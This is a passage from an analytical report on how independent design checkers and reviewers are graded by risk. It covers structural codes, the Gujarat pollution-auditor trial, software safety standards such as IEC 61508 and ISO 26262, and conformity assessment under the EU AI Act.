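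The three cases suggest that a regulator who relies on a simple count of errors could neglect design checks where they matter most. They cannot establish a general pattern, because there are only three and they come from a collection chosen for its technical detail and interesting lessons.

### Why failures cannot give a detection rate

To calculate a checking efficiency, one needs to know how many errors the checker found (F) and how many the checker missed (M):

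c = F / (F + M)

Collapses reveal some of the errors that outside checkers missed and none of the errors they caught. Suppose investigators trace 20 failures to errors that checkers missed. A database of failures would look the same whether those checkers had caught 5 other errors (20 percent of the total) or 380 (95 percent).

Even M is incomplete, because many missed errors never cause a failure. Terwel and colleagues point out that real structures are often stronger than their calculations suggest, and that cracks can give people time to leave. A building may stand for decades without anyone noticing a serious design error. Counting only the missed errors that led to collapses would make the checkers look better than they were.

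Comparing failure rates between tiers of checking creates another problem, because codes send the most difficult structures to the most independent checkers. Suppose 1 in 100 simple designs contains a serious error and a colleague's check finds 60 percent of such errors. Suppose also that 10 in 100 complex designs contain one and an outside check finds 80 percent. The remaining rates are

simple designs: 1% × 0.4 = 0.4%

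complex designs: 10% × 0.2 = 2%

Serious errors would be five times as common in the designs that went to an outside checker, even though the outside check was the better of the two, so a regulator who looked only at the error rates might abolish outside checks.

Comparisons between countries do not solve this. No government has assigned tiers of checking at random, and countries with stricter checks may also differ in their training, climate, liability laws and types of building. Collapses are also so rare that chance has a large effect on the counts. At an annual probability of 1 in 100,000, a group of 10,000 buildings would have about one collapse in ten years, so even if a check halved the risk, the difference could not be clearly detected.

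A better approach would be to compare the errors found in bridges just above and below the boundary between two categories, since those bridges should be about equally difficult. In the British highway system, a bridge with a span of 51 meters needs a check by a separate organization, while a similar bridge with a span of 49 meters may need only a separate team. Researchers would have to watch for designers who shorten a span to avoid the higher category, and for authorities that move a bridge across the boundary because they are worried about it.

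### What checkers' own records could add

Data on the errors that checkers find before construction would supply the missing number, and Germany would be a natural place to collect it. Hennecke (2021), in *Vier-Augen-Prinzip erhöht die Sicherheit am Bau*, describes a system in which building authorities use private engineers licensed by the state to check other people's designs. These engineers also design structures, which Hennecke regards as a strength because it keeps them in touch with practice. It may also give them the same habits as the designers they check.

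Hennecke, writing for the Bavarian chamber of engineers, argues that painful experience with disasters has led even countries committed to deregulation to ask how Germany's system of checking engineers works. Their interest shows the system has a good reputation. Measuring its effect would require the checking engineers to record each error, how serious it was and whether the designer corrected it.

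Recording errors on this scale is possible. In *The Role of Early Detection of Human Errors in Building Projects*, Josephson and Larsson analyzed 2,879 human errors as chains from cause to defect to consequences and correction. In most chains, several errors and defects occurred before anyone detected the problem. They argue that well-planned inspections could break such chains earlier and significantly reduce the cost of poor quality.

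A record of what one checker found would still leave out what that checker missed. Researchers could estimate the missing part by giving a sample of designs to a second checker who has not seen the first one's findings. If the first finds n<sub>1</sub> errors, the second finds n<sub>2</sub> and m errors appear on both lists, an estimate of the total is

N = n<sub>1</sub>n<sub>2</sub> / m

Suppose the first checker finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The estimated total is 40, so the first checker found 75 percent and the second 60 percent. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

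The estimate assumes that the two checkers' misses are independent. If the designs contained another 10 errors that both missed because they relied on the same software or the same wrong assumption, their lists and the estimate of 40 would not change, but the first checker's true efficiency would be 60 percent instead of 75. The second checker in such a study should therefore use a different method and work from the original data.

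## Does it matter who chooses and pays the checker?

The best evidence suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the checker. In a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, factories stopped choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The auditors became 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the legal limit. Nobody appears to have run a similar trial on structural checks, and countries appoint structural checkers in very different ways. In England, a public regulator replaced client-chosen inspectors for tall residential buildings in 2023, and long delays followed.

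### The designer's choice and the developer's choice

Under National Highways' rules, the authority can refuse an unqualified outside checker. But a designer who knows three qualified firms can still propose the one that raises the fewest objections, and the authority will see only that firm's name.

Singapore's rules focus on the checker's other ties to the project. In 1986 the Hotel New World, a six-story building, collapsed and killed 33 people. The inquiry found that the structural design had left out the building's own weight, an omission that a second set of calculations could have exposed. Singapore then passed a law requiring an accredited checker for most building structures. The checker must be an experienced engineer on a government register, must do original calculations for the key structural elements, and may not have a professional or financial interest in the project. Partners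 and employees of the developer, designer or builder may not serve as the checker.

However, the developer appoints the accredited checker. The law removes the checker's stake in the current building, but the checker still hopes the developer will hire them for the next one.

### Two kinds of checking engineer in Germany

Germany's 16 states write their own building rules, often from a model their ministers have agreed on. The model for structural checkers, the Bauministerkonferenz's *Muster-Verordnung über die Prüfingenieure und Prüfsachverständigen nach § 85 Abs. 2 MBO* (2012), defines two roles. A checking engineer (*Prüfingenieur*) works for the building authority, while a checking expert (*Prüfsachverständiger*) works for the client, who may not give the expert instructions about the check. Hennecke's account, in which authorities use licensed private engineers, therefore covers only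 the first role.

Both roles require the same qualifications. Candidates need at least ten years of relevant experience, including five years preparing structural calculations, and must pass an examination that they can retake only twice. Neither kind of checker may work on a project that they, their staff or their business partners have already taken part in.

The *Begründung* (Hessen, 2006), the official reasons for Hesse's regulation, explains why only the checking expert needs an explicit guarantee of independence. A checking engineer is independent of the client because the engineer depends entirely on the authority for the work.

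The states divide the work differently. Hesse recognizes both roles for structural checks. In Baden-Württemberg, the authority may pass all or part of the check to a public test office or a checking engineer, according to Landesstelle für Bautechnik's *Bautechnische Prüfung*. FIM-Portal's *Prüfingenieure für Baustatik Anerkennung* describes how authorities in North Rhine-Westphalia may also assign checks to recognized engineers when they process a building permit. Berlin's 2010 regulation set up a hybrid in which the client applies for the check, but the engineer works under the authority's supervision as its "extended arm", according to Senatsverwaltung für Stadtentwicklung's *Begründung zur Bautechnischen Prüfungsverordnung (BauPrüfV)* (2010).

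Bavaria comes closest to letting the consequences of failure determine who appoints the checker. Under the state's building code, the *BayBO*, larger ordinary buildings need a certificate from a checking expert. This expert works for the client under the *PrüfVBau*, so the developer of a large apartment block can hire the checker. If a building of this size is also a special building, such as a high-rise, hospital or large assembly hall, the authority must check the structure itself or assign a checking engineer or test office.

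The Bavarian building ministry's circular *Vollzug der Verordnung über die Prüfingenieure, Prüfämter und Prüfsachverständigen im Bauwesen* (Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Wohnen, Bau und Verkehr, 2025) explains the rules for special buildings to local authorities. The authority alone selects the checker, whatever the client, architect or structural designer wants, and should spread the work evenly among suitable engineers in the region. If a client orders a report in advance without the authority, the report is invalid. Once the check has begun, the authority may reassign it only for an important reason, and the client's wish does not count as an important reason.

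State regulation also sets the fees for both kinds of checker, and neither may charge more or less. Time-based fees are €142 an hour, a rate tied to the salary of a senior civil servant. Checking engineers should not answer clients who ask around for the cheapest offer. The reviewer of the Florida footbridge cut both the price and the scope of the review after negotiating with the designer, which would have been illegal in Bavaria.

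The applicant for a special building still bears the cost, because the authority passes on the fee. But Bavaria does not let the client choose the checker, negotiate the fee or withdraw the job. For ordinary buildings, the client can still choose the checker. The fixed fee stops experts from competing on price, but they could still attract clients by being lenient.

Bavaria is a promising place to isolate the effect of who appoints the checker, because engineers with equivalent licenses work under both arrangements for regulated fees. A researcher would need to compare similar structures, since special buildings are often harder to design.

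### The Gujarat trial

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe an experiment they ran with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Factories there with high pollution potential had to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the factory and the regulator.

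The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could ban those who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

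The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 eligible factories to a reformed system and left the rest under the ordinary one. Random assignment matters because cleaner factories might otherwise choose stricter auditors, which would make strict auditors look effective even if they changed nothing. The two systems differed as follows:

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
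| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Repeat measurements | Little oversight | Unannounced back-checks of a random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

In a back-check, staff from an independent engineering college visited the factory, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the college would repeat. If each report has a 20 percent chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies ten has a probability of

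1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> = 0.89

that at least one of them gets a second look.

To set pay in the second year, the researchers calculated the gap for each pollutant as

(auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of the back-check readings

If an auditor reported 200 and the back-check found 260, with a standard deviation of 120, the gap would be −0.5. The researchers averaged the gaps for water and air pollutants into one score. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average payment at 45,000.

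Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of factories under the ordinary system. At these factories, 29 percent of the audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they looked less suspicious than very low ones. Auditors in the reformed system were 23 percentage points less likely to make such a false report, which implies a rate of about 6 percent.

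Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. The improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under one system with its own reports under the other. The same firms, with the same training and equipment, reported truthfully more often when the factory was not their customer, so a regulator that examined only their qualifications would have missed the difference.

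The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for large violations. The better reports therefore changed what the factories did, but this depended on the regulator being willing to act on them.

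The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment, central payment, back-checks or accuracy pay would achieve alone. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that accuracy pay further improved reporting in the second year. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a side payment from the factory. Without random assignment, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. Both arguments are plausible, but the trial did not test them.

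### From factories to buildings

The auditors in Gujarat mostly misreported something they could have measured correctly. A structural checker who overlooks a load may be honest, and changing who pays the checker will not make the load easier to notice. At Ramsgate, having the port authority or the government appoint the certifier would have helped only if they had chosen one who understood the supports better. The trial is most relevant when a checker suspects a problem but hesitates to report it, or agrees to leave out part of the work.

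Clients also differ in how much they benefit from an accurate check. A factory owner can profit from a false pollution reading while other people breathe the smoke. A building's owner loses money, and possibly much more, if the building collapses, so has a reason to want a good check. This reason is weaker for a developer who will sell every apartment within a year, and for a contractor who faces a certain penalty for finishing late but only a small chance of a collapse.

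Back-checks are also harder to organize for structures. Repeating a pollution reading takes a visit and a laboratory test, whereas repeating a structural check could cost as much as the original. If a check costs €50,000, rechecking a random fifth of projects would add an average of €10,000 per project. The second checker could also make the same mistake as the first. Even so, an authority could afford to recheck selected parts, such as the main connections or the list of loads, without telling the first checker in advance which ones.

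The trial gives strong reason to doubt that licensing and rotation are enough, because Gujarat had both and its ordinary audits were still often false. Germany and Singapore license their checkers far more strictly, and their engineers have more to lose, so there is no reason to assume that close to 29 percent of their certificates are false. But a license does not remove the incentive to please the client when the client chooses the checker.

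### England takes the choice away

From the mid-1980s, developers in England could choose who checked that their buildings met the building regulations, including the rules on structure and fire. They could use the local council or hire a private approved inspector. After a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, the government asked the engineer Judith Hackitt to review the system. Her final report, in 2018, criticized the conflict of interest in letting developers pick their own regulator and recommended ending this choice for high-rise residential buildings.

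The local council's building control department oversaw the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower, and the public inquiry found in 2024 that the department had failed in its duty. Grenfell is therefore not evidence that private inspectors do worse work than public ones. The inquiry argued that competition affected councils as well as private inspectors, because councils that could lose work also had a reason to keep developers happy. It recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should perform building control. The government set up the panel with Hackitt as its chair.

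The Building Safety Act 2022 created the Building Safety Regulator, which in October 2023 became the only building control authority for higher-risk buildings. These are mainly residential buildings at least 18 meters or seven stories high. The client pays the regulator's charges but cannot choose a different checker. The regulator must approve the design before construction begins and the finished building before residents move in. For other buildings, clients can still choose between the council and a private firm, although individual inspectors must now register and demonstrate their competence.

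The new regulator was supposed to decide applications for new buildings within 12 weeks, but many took more than six months. Developers complained about unclear guidance and slow replies, while the regulator complained about applications that did not show how the building would meet the rules. For each application, it also had to assemble a team of outside specialists, who were scarce. In June 2025 the government announced new leadership and a faster process, and the regulator began to handle new-build applications with an in-house team. In January 2026 it left the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, and became a separate body.

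A small shortage of staff can cause long delays when applicants cannot use another regulator. Suppose a regulator receives 10 applications a week and can decide 8. After a year, 104 applications are waiting, and a new applicant will wait 13 weeks before anyone opens the file. Under the old system, a developer facing that queue would have hired a different checker.

We can learn less about safety from the English reform than from the Gujarat trial, because the reform had no comparison group and the government changed several things at once. Developers could no longer choose their inspector, and they also had to produce much more documentation and wait for formal approval before building. Any of these changes could have caused delays. A rejected application also doesn't necessarily mean the regulator prevented a dangerous building, since the application may only have lacked a document.

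### The case for letting clients hire their own checker

Letting clients hire their own checkers has real advantages, as England's delays show. A client can look for a checker who is free next week, and can bring the checker in early, while the design is still easy to change. The designer of an unusual bridge may also know better than a public official which engineers understand that kind of bridge. If checkers are scarce, clients can offer more money, which encourages firms to train more.

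However, all of them concern finding a capable person quickly, and an authority can do that without employing the checkers itself. The checking engineers who work for Bavarian authorities are private practitioners, as the auditors in Gujarat were. In both years, more auditors volunteered for Gujarat's reformed system than it needed, probably because it paid enough to cover the work. Factories in the two groups were also about equally likely to submit an audit. Taking the choice of auditor away from the factories therefore did not cause a shortage of auditors or noticeably reduce the number of audits, although measuring pollution is more routine than checking a long-span bridge.

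Supply could still become a problem where the standard for a license is high. The Bavarian ministry listed two newly recognized structural checking engineers in 2025 and four who would reach the age limit in 2026. Two years of figures do not establish a trend, but an authority that restricts both who may check and what they may charge needs to monitor whether enough engineers still want to do the work. If the fixed fee is so low that checkers lose money, they have a reason to do less checking.

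Liability is another argument for private appointment. The Senatsverwaltung für Stadtentwicklung explains that people in Berlin who are harmed by a checking engineer's mistake claim against the state, which can recover the money from the engineer only in cases of intent or gross negligence. By 2010 Berlin knew of no case in which it had done so. An expert hired by the client does not have this protection and so may check more carefully. The authority can compensate by supervising its engineers closely and revoking the licenses of careless ones, if it can identify them.

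Expertise is the strongest reason to give the designer or client some say in choosing the checker. If only four firms in a country understand a new kind of cable, an authority that picks the next engineer on a list may get a checker who cannot follow the design. The British procedure handles this reasonably well, because the designer suggests a specialist and the authority can refuse. The authority could keep most of that benefit and reduce the designer's influence by asking for several qualified names, choosing one itself and paying enough for a full check.

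## How do software safety standards grade independence?

The main safety standards for software in industrial equipment, cars and aircraft all require a more independent reviewer, or more reviews by independent people, when a failure would do more harm. But most accept a reviewer from the same company even at the highest grade. IEEE 1012, a general standard for checking systems and software, treats control of the reviewer's budget as a separate kind of independence. There is little evidence that reviews at the higher grades find more faults.

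### A person, a department or an organization

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic and software systems that keep equipment safe, such as a controller that shuts down a chemical reactor when its pressure gets too high. Before the hazard is present, someone must carry out a functional safety assessment to judge whether the system provides the safety required.

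Two tables determine how independent this assessor must be. One covers hazard analysis, planning, installation and operation, and bases the required independence on the consequences of a failure. The other covers the design of the electronics and software, and bases it on the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade for how reliably the system must work. A SIL 1 system that acts only in emergencies may fail between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it is needed, and each further level is ten times stricter.

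The two tables follow the same pattern. In the final draft of the first edition, IEC (1997), it looks like this:

| Consequence (first table) | SIL (second table) | Assessor for a familiar, simple design | Assessor for a new or complex design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
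| Several deaths | 3 | Independent department | Independent organization |
| Very many deaths | 4 | Independent organization | Independent organization |

IEC 61508 combines the two approaches from structural engineering. Harm determines the row, as in EN 1990, while novelty and complexity can move the design up a tier, as in CG 300. The 1997 text only "highly recommended" these tiers, and a company could choose a lower one if it wrote down its reasons. According to *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from the industrial control system maker Yokogawa, the tiers are minimum requirements in the 2010 edition.

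A system can fall in different rows of the two tables because its SIL depends on how much the other safeguards reduce the risk. Suppose a dangerous rise in pressure occurs once every 10 years and would cause an explosion that kills several people. The owner wants no more than one explosion in 20,000 years, so the safeguards together may fail only once in 2,000 pressure rises. If the controller is the only safeguard, it needs SIL 3, and a separate department or organization must assess its design. If the plant also has a relief valve that fails once in 100 times, the controller may fail once in 20 times. It then needs only SIL 1, and a single independent person may assess its design. The explosion would still kill as many people, so the hazard analysis still needs the more independent assessor. That independence matters because the lower SIL is justified only if the analysis is right about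 the valve.

A large firm can use an internal group as its "independent organization" if the group has separate management and resources, while a small firm may have to hire outsiders even to find an independent person. Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted the scheme for American mines and also defined a third party to include a separate division or subsidiary. At the two higher of their three levels, they recommended yearly follow-up assessments by assessors as independent as the first ones, which would rule out hiring an outside assessor for the launch and relying on the design team afterward.

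Assessors under IEC 61508 must have access to everyone involved and to all relevant information and equipment. They must also approve the assessment plan, including its scope. The reviewer of the Florida footbridge could have used such a rule to refuse a review that left out the connections.

The assessment can still be brief. According to Lundteigen's university course text *Functional Safety* (2026), an outside company often does it and checks only samples of the main documents. One or two people typically prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on interviews. Like the British technical approval authority, they mostly examine the premises and methods, and leave detailed testing to others. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) reports that many companies notice late in a project that their assessor is not independent enough, sometimes because the assessor has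 joined the development team. Intertek sells these assessments, so it has an interest in making the problem look common.

### From a braking fault to a reviewer

ISO 26262, the standard for the electronics and software in road vehicles, grades hazards with three ratings:

- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E1 (a very rare driving situation) to E4 (more than 10 percent of driving time).
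- Controllability runs from C1 (at least 99 percent of drivers or other road users could avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than 90 percent could).

A hazard's ratings for severity, exposure and controllability together give its Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. A hazard below ASIL A needs only ordinary quality management. Engineers look up the level in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer.

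A car's automatic emergency brake might wrongly detect an obstacle and brake hard on a highway. Another vehicle could crash into the car from behind at high speed, so the severity is S3. People spend a lot of time driving on highways with traffic behind them, so the exposure is E4. If the driver behind has too little time to react, the controllability is C3. The sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which corresponds to ASIL D.

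The level then determines who does the "confirmation measures". These are reviews of important documents, an audit of the development process, and an assessment of whether the function is safe overall. The assessment also takes account of the results of the reviews and the audit, as 42how, an automotive website, explains. ISO 26262 has four grades of independence for these measures:

| Grade | Who does the work |
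|---|---|
| I0 | The measure is only recommended, but if the company does it, someone other than the author must do it |
| I1 | Someone other than the author |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

For the overall safety assessment, the sums and grades match up as follows:

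| Sum of ratings | Level | Independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D | I3 |
| 9 | ASIL C | I2 |
| 8 | ASIL B | I0 |
| 7 | ASIL A | No assessment required |
| 6 or less | Quality management only | No assessment required |

The emergency brake therefore needs an assessor at grade I3. The assessor can be a colleague from another department, as long as the head of the braking department does not control the assessor's work, staff or budget and cannot overrule the assessor to release the car.

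A small change in one rating can change how independent the assessor must be. If the engineers argue that 92 percent of drivers behind would avoid a crash, controllability becomes C2, the sum falls to 9, and a member of a neighboring team may do the assessment. Nobody can measure that percentage precisely before the car is on the road, and the people who estimate it may prefer a quicker review. ISO 26262 guards against this by requiring a review at grade I3 of the hazard analysis, which contains the ratings, whatever the resulting level. A team can therefore get a less independent assessor only if somebody outside its department has reviewed the ratings.

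Rare situations also lower the level. If a fault could kill someone and drivers could not control it, but it matters only in a very rare situation, it gets 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, or ASIL A, and needs no overall assessment. This makes sense for the risk to one driver. But engineers are not allowed to consider the number of vehicles when they rate exposure, so the fault gets the same kind of reviewer whether the company sells a thousand cars or ten million.

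### Another person for aircraft software

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, grades by severity. A safety assessment of the whole aircraft system determines how bad the effects of a software failure could be, and the answer sets the software level. Each level has a list of objectives, such as showing that the code meets its requirements, and people independent of the work must meet some of them. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, a page from a company that sells testing tools, gives these numbers:

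| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 (46%) |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 (30%) |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 (13%) |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 (19%) |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Another common count of the objectives that need independence is 30, 18, 5 and 2 for Levels A to D, three fewer at each level than the other count. By either count, Level A has 12 more of these objectives than Level B. The two levels have almost the same total number of objectives, so much of the difference between them is in how many need an independent person.

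DO-178C does not require the checker to be more separate from the developer at level A than at level B, whereas EN 1990 and IEC 61508 assign the check to another organization as the stakes rise. According to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a summary by another toolmaker, the official guidance does not require the checker to be in a different company or even a different reporting structure. A suitable software tool can also replace the second person.

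The aim is to prevent one misreading of a requirement from affecting both the program and its test. Suppose a requirement states that an alarm must sound "below 500 feet", meaning height above the ground. A programmer who takes it to mean height above sea level will write the wrong code, and would probably write a test that the wrong code passes. So the person who tests the detailed requirements must be someone other than the person who wrote the code. The programmer may write tests of high-level requirements, because teams usually work out those requirements together. A second person may still misread a requirement the same way. Knight and Leveson's programmers often made the same mistakes even though they worked alone.

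Britain's aviation rules apply a similar principle to the evidence that an aircraft design meets the regulations. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) guidance *AMC 21.A.239(b) Design assurance system*, the person who verifies this evidence must not have created it but may work with those who did. This is much looser than CG 300, which bars the designer and checker from exchanging calculations. The CAA's version for light aircraft, *AMC-ELA No 1 to 21.A.239(b) Design assurance system*, lets people in small firms combine most roles and requires a second person only for verification.

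These rules probably work better in aviation than they would on their own, because a public authority also has to approve the aircraft. LDRA says developers of aircraft software should agree early with the authority on how independent their checks will be, and then go through several audits. A company could copy the rule about a second person and still lack this outside control.

### Separate methods, managers and money

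IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers verification (whether a product meets its specification) and validation (whether it does what its users need), often called IV&V when done independently. The current edition, IEEE (2025), sets requirements by integrity level, and IEEE's *System, Software, and Hardware Verification and Validation* (2016) has four levels. In the standard's example scheme, the level depends on how serious an error's consequences are and how likely they are.

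IEEE 1012 separates three kinds of independence:

- Technical independence means that the reviewers did not develop the system, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where possible.
- Managerial independence means that an organization outside the development project decides what to examine and how, and that the reviewers can report problems without the developer's permission.
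- Financial independence means that the developer does not control the reviewers' budget.

The highest integrity level generally calls for all three. At lower levels, a company may use its own staff and accept weaker independence in some or all respects.

This distinction helps explain why a separate organization can still be a weak check. The certifier at Ramsgate lacked technical independence from the designers, and the reviewer of the Florida footbridge lacked financial independence.

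The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say that independent verification and validation (IV&V) should examine more of the software when an undiscovered error would be costly, the software has changed a lot and deadlines are critical. They add that the same deadlines, together with a tight budget, can lead managers to cut the review. Protecting the review budget takes that decision away from the managers who have to meet the deadline.

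### What should raise the tier?

The standards disagree about whether severity should be enough:

| Standard | What leads to more independence | Most independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Consequences or SIL, plus novelty and complexity | A separate organization, possibly in-house |
| ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure and controllability | Someone from another department |
| DO-178C | Severity | Another person, for more of the objectives |
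| IEEE 1012 | Consequences and likelihood | A group with separate methods, management and budget |

Severity is easier to judge than exposure or controllability. Engineers usually know that a brake failure can kill, but they may have little data on how often drivers will meet a situation or how they will react. A rule based on severity alone is therefore harder to manipulate, but it requires the same check for a remote danger as for one that people face every day. Adding exposure and controllability directs scarce reviewers to the larger risks, but only if engineers estimate both honestly. This makes the independent review of hazard ratings in ISO 26262 especially valuable.

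### Do more independent reviewers find more software faults?

There is only weak evidence that reviewers from outside a project find more problems than a separate team inside it would. NASA runs its independent verification and validation (IV&V) program under its central safety office instead of under the spacecraft projects, but it does not pick projects for review at random. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) refers to a risk assessment across the agency's portfolio, which NASA uses to decide where IV&V is most needed. The software that gets the most independent review is therefore likely to be the most difficult, as with bridges. If the reviewers found many problems, that would show that their work was useful, but not that a separate team inside the project would have found fewer.

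Aircraft software offers only indirect evidence about the value of independence. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) discusses the evidence that DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, is effective, and several possible explanations. Even if the standard works very well, its safety record cannot show how much independence contributes, because developers of the most critical software have to meet dozens of objectives at once, and aircraft makers also use backup systems and learn from accidents.

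A software company could test this by planting errors, as researchers could for structural checks. The errors should include coding slips and misread requirements, since DO-178C relies on a second person mainly to catch misreadings.

### AI under the next edition of IEC 61508

Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety systems. An AI system learns much of its behavior from data, so engineers have no complete specification to check it against and cannot review it line by line as they would an ordinary program.

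The third edition will allow some AI. It uses three classes of software technology from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on AI and functional safety. Engineers can develop and review class I software under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft sent to national committees that year, covers class I directly and class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate specification for AI. For class III, a SIL can apply only to the hardware that runs the software.

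The draft also has a new binding annex with separate independence tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. Companies that use class I or II AI in a safety system would have to follow these tables. According to IEC (2026), voting closed on November 13, 2026, and the new edition is still in development. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

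A large language model that decided when to shut down a reactor would probably belong in class III, because nobody can yet fully specify its behavior or verify it for every input. A more independent assessor would not make it acceptable under the standard, because the assessor would have no agreed method for judging it.

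## Who checks AI systems now, and does independence rise with the stakes?

As of December 2026, the rules on AI only sometimes require a more independent checker when the possible harm is greater. The EU's AI Act can require an outside assessor for a system that recognizes faces, but it lets the maker of a system that helps run a power grid assess its own work. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models calls for external evaluators, with two exemptions. California and New York require developers to disclose how they use outside reviewers but do not require them to hire any, and the leading developers' own policies leave most decisions about outside review to the developer. The proposed AI Assurance Levels are the closest to the structural codes, because the auditors become more independent at each level, but nobody has settled which systems need which level.

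### Two routes under the AI Act

The AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their use. Before a company may sell a system for a "high-risk" use or put it into service, a conformity assessment must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out two main routes for this assessment.

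Under the first route, called internal control, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) does the assessment. The procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, has the provider verify its own quality management system and compare its own technical documentation with the requirements. Under the second route, the assessor is a notified body, an outside organization that a national authority has approved to assess products.

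| High-risk use | Who assesses the system |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as identifying faces in a crowd | The provider or a notified body, depending on the use of official standards |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, courts and elections | The provider |
| Products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires |

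If an AI system that switches power lines counts as a safety component of the grid, it belongs in the second row. Its failure could black out a region, yet its provider may assess it alone, as EN 1990 suggests for a greenhouse. The Act also protects fundamental rights, and a face-recognition system can violate the rights of many people at once. AI systems that screen job applicants or asylum seekers can do the same, but they go through internal control.

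According to a recital to the original Act, outside assessment should at first have a narrow scope because professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but AI involves different risks. The Commission can later extend the notified-body route to the other uses in the second row, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

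For biometric systems, the assessment route depends on technical standards. A provider that fully applies the EU's harmonized standards, or substitutes called common specifications, may either assess its own system or use a notified body. It must use a notified body if neither exists, if it has applied the standards only in part, or for any part of a standard that carries an official restriction. As with departures under the British highway rules, familiar methods are allowed a lighter check, even if a failure would do the same harm. Once standards are available, fewer biometric systems will probably need an outside assessor.

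The provider may also choose its notified body, so a notified body that wants more business has a reason to be lenient. If police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use the biometric system, Article 43 removes this choice, and a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

For products, the AI requirements become part of the existing assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has followed all the relevant standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may skip the assessor only if it has also applied standards that cover all the AI requirements. A substantial modification to any high-risk system requires a new assessment, much as a change to a British bridge requires an addendum to its approval. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented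 in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

None of this is compulsory yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirements to December 2, 2027 for the uses in the first two rows and to August 2, 2028 for products. The recitals cite delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. The Omnibus also amended Article 43 and removed machinery from the products to which the AI requirements apply directly. Its recitals still describe biometrics as the only use in the first two rows for which notified bodies need a designation.

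### Outside evaluators for the most advanced models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The number of calculations roughly indicates what a model can do, much as the span of a bridge roughly indicates how hard the bridge is to design.

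Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models...*, August 2026). The Omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

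The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and then the developer does not choose the checker. But it uses this power only when it lacks the information to judge compliance or wants to investigate a systemic risk. A developer can release a model without such an evaluation, whereas the builder of a large British bridge cannot start construction until the authority has accepted the check certificate.

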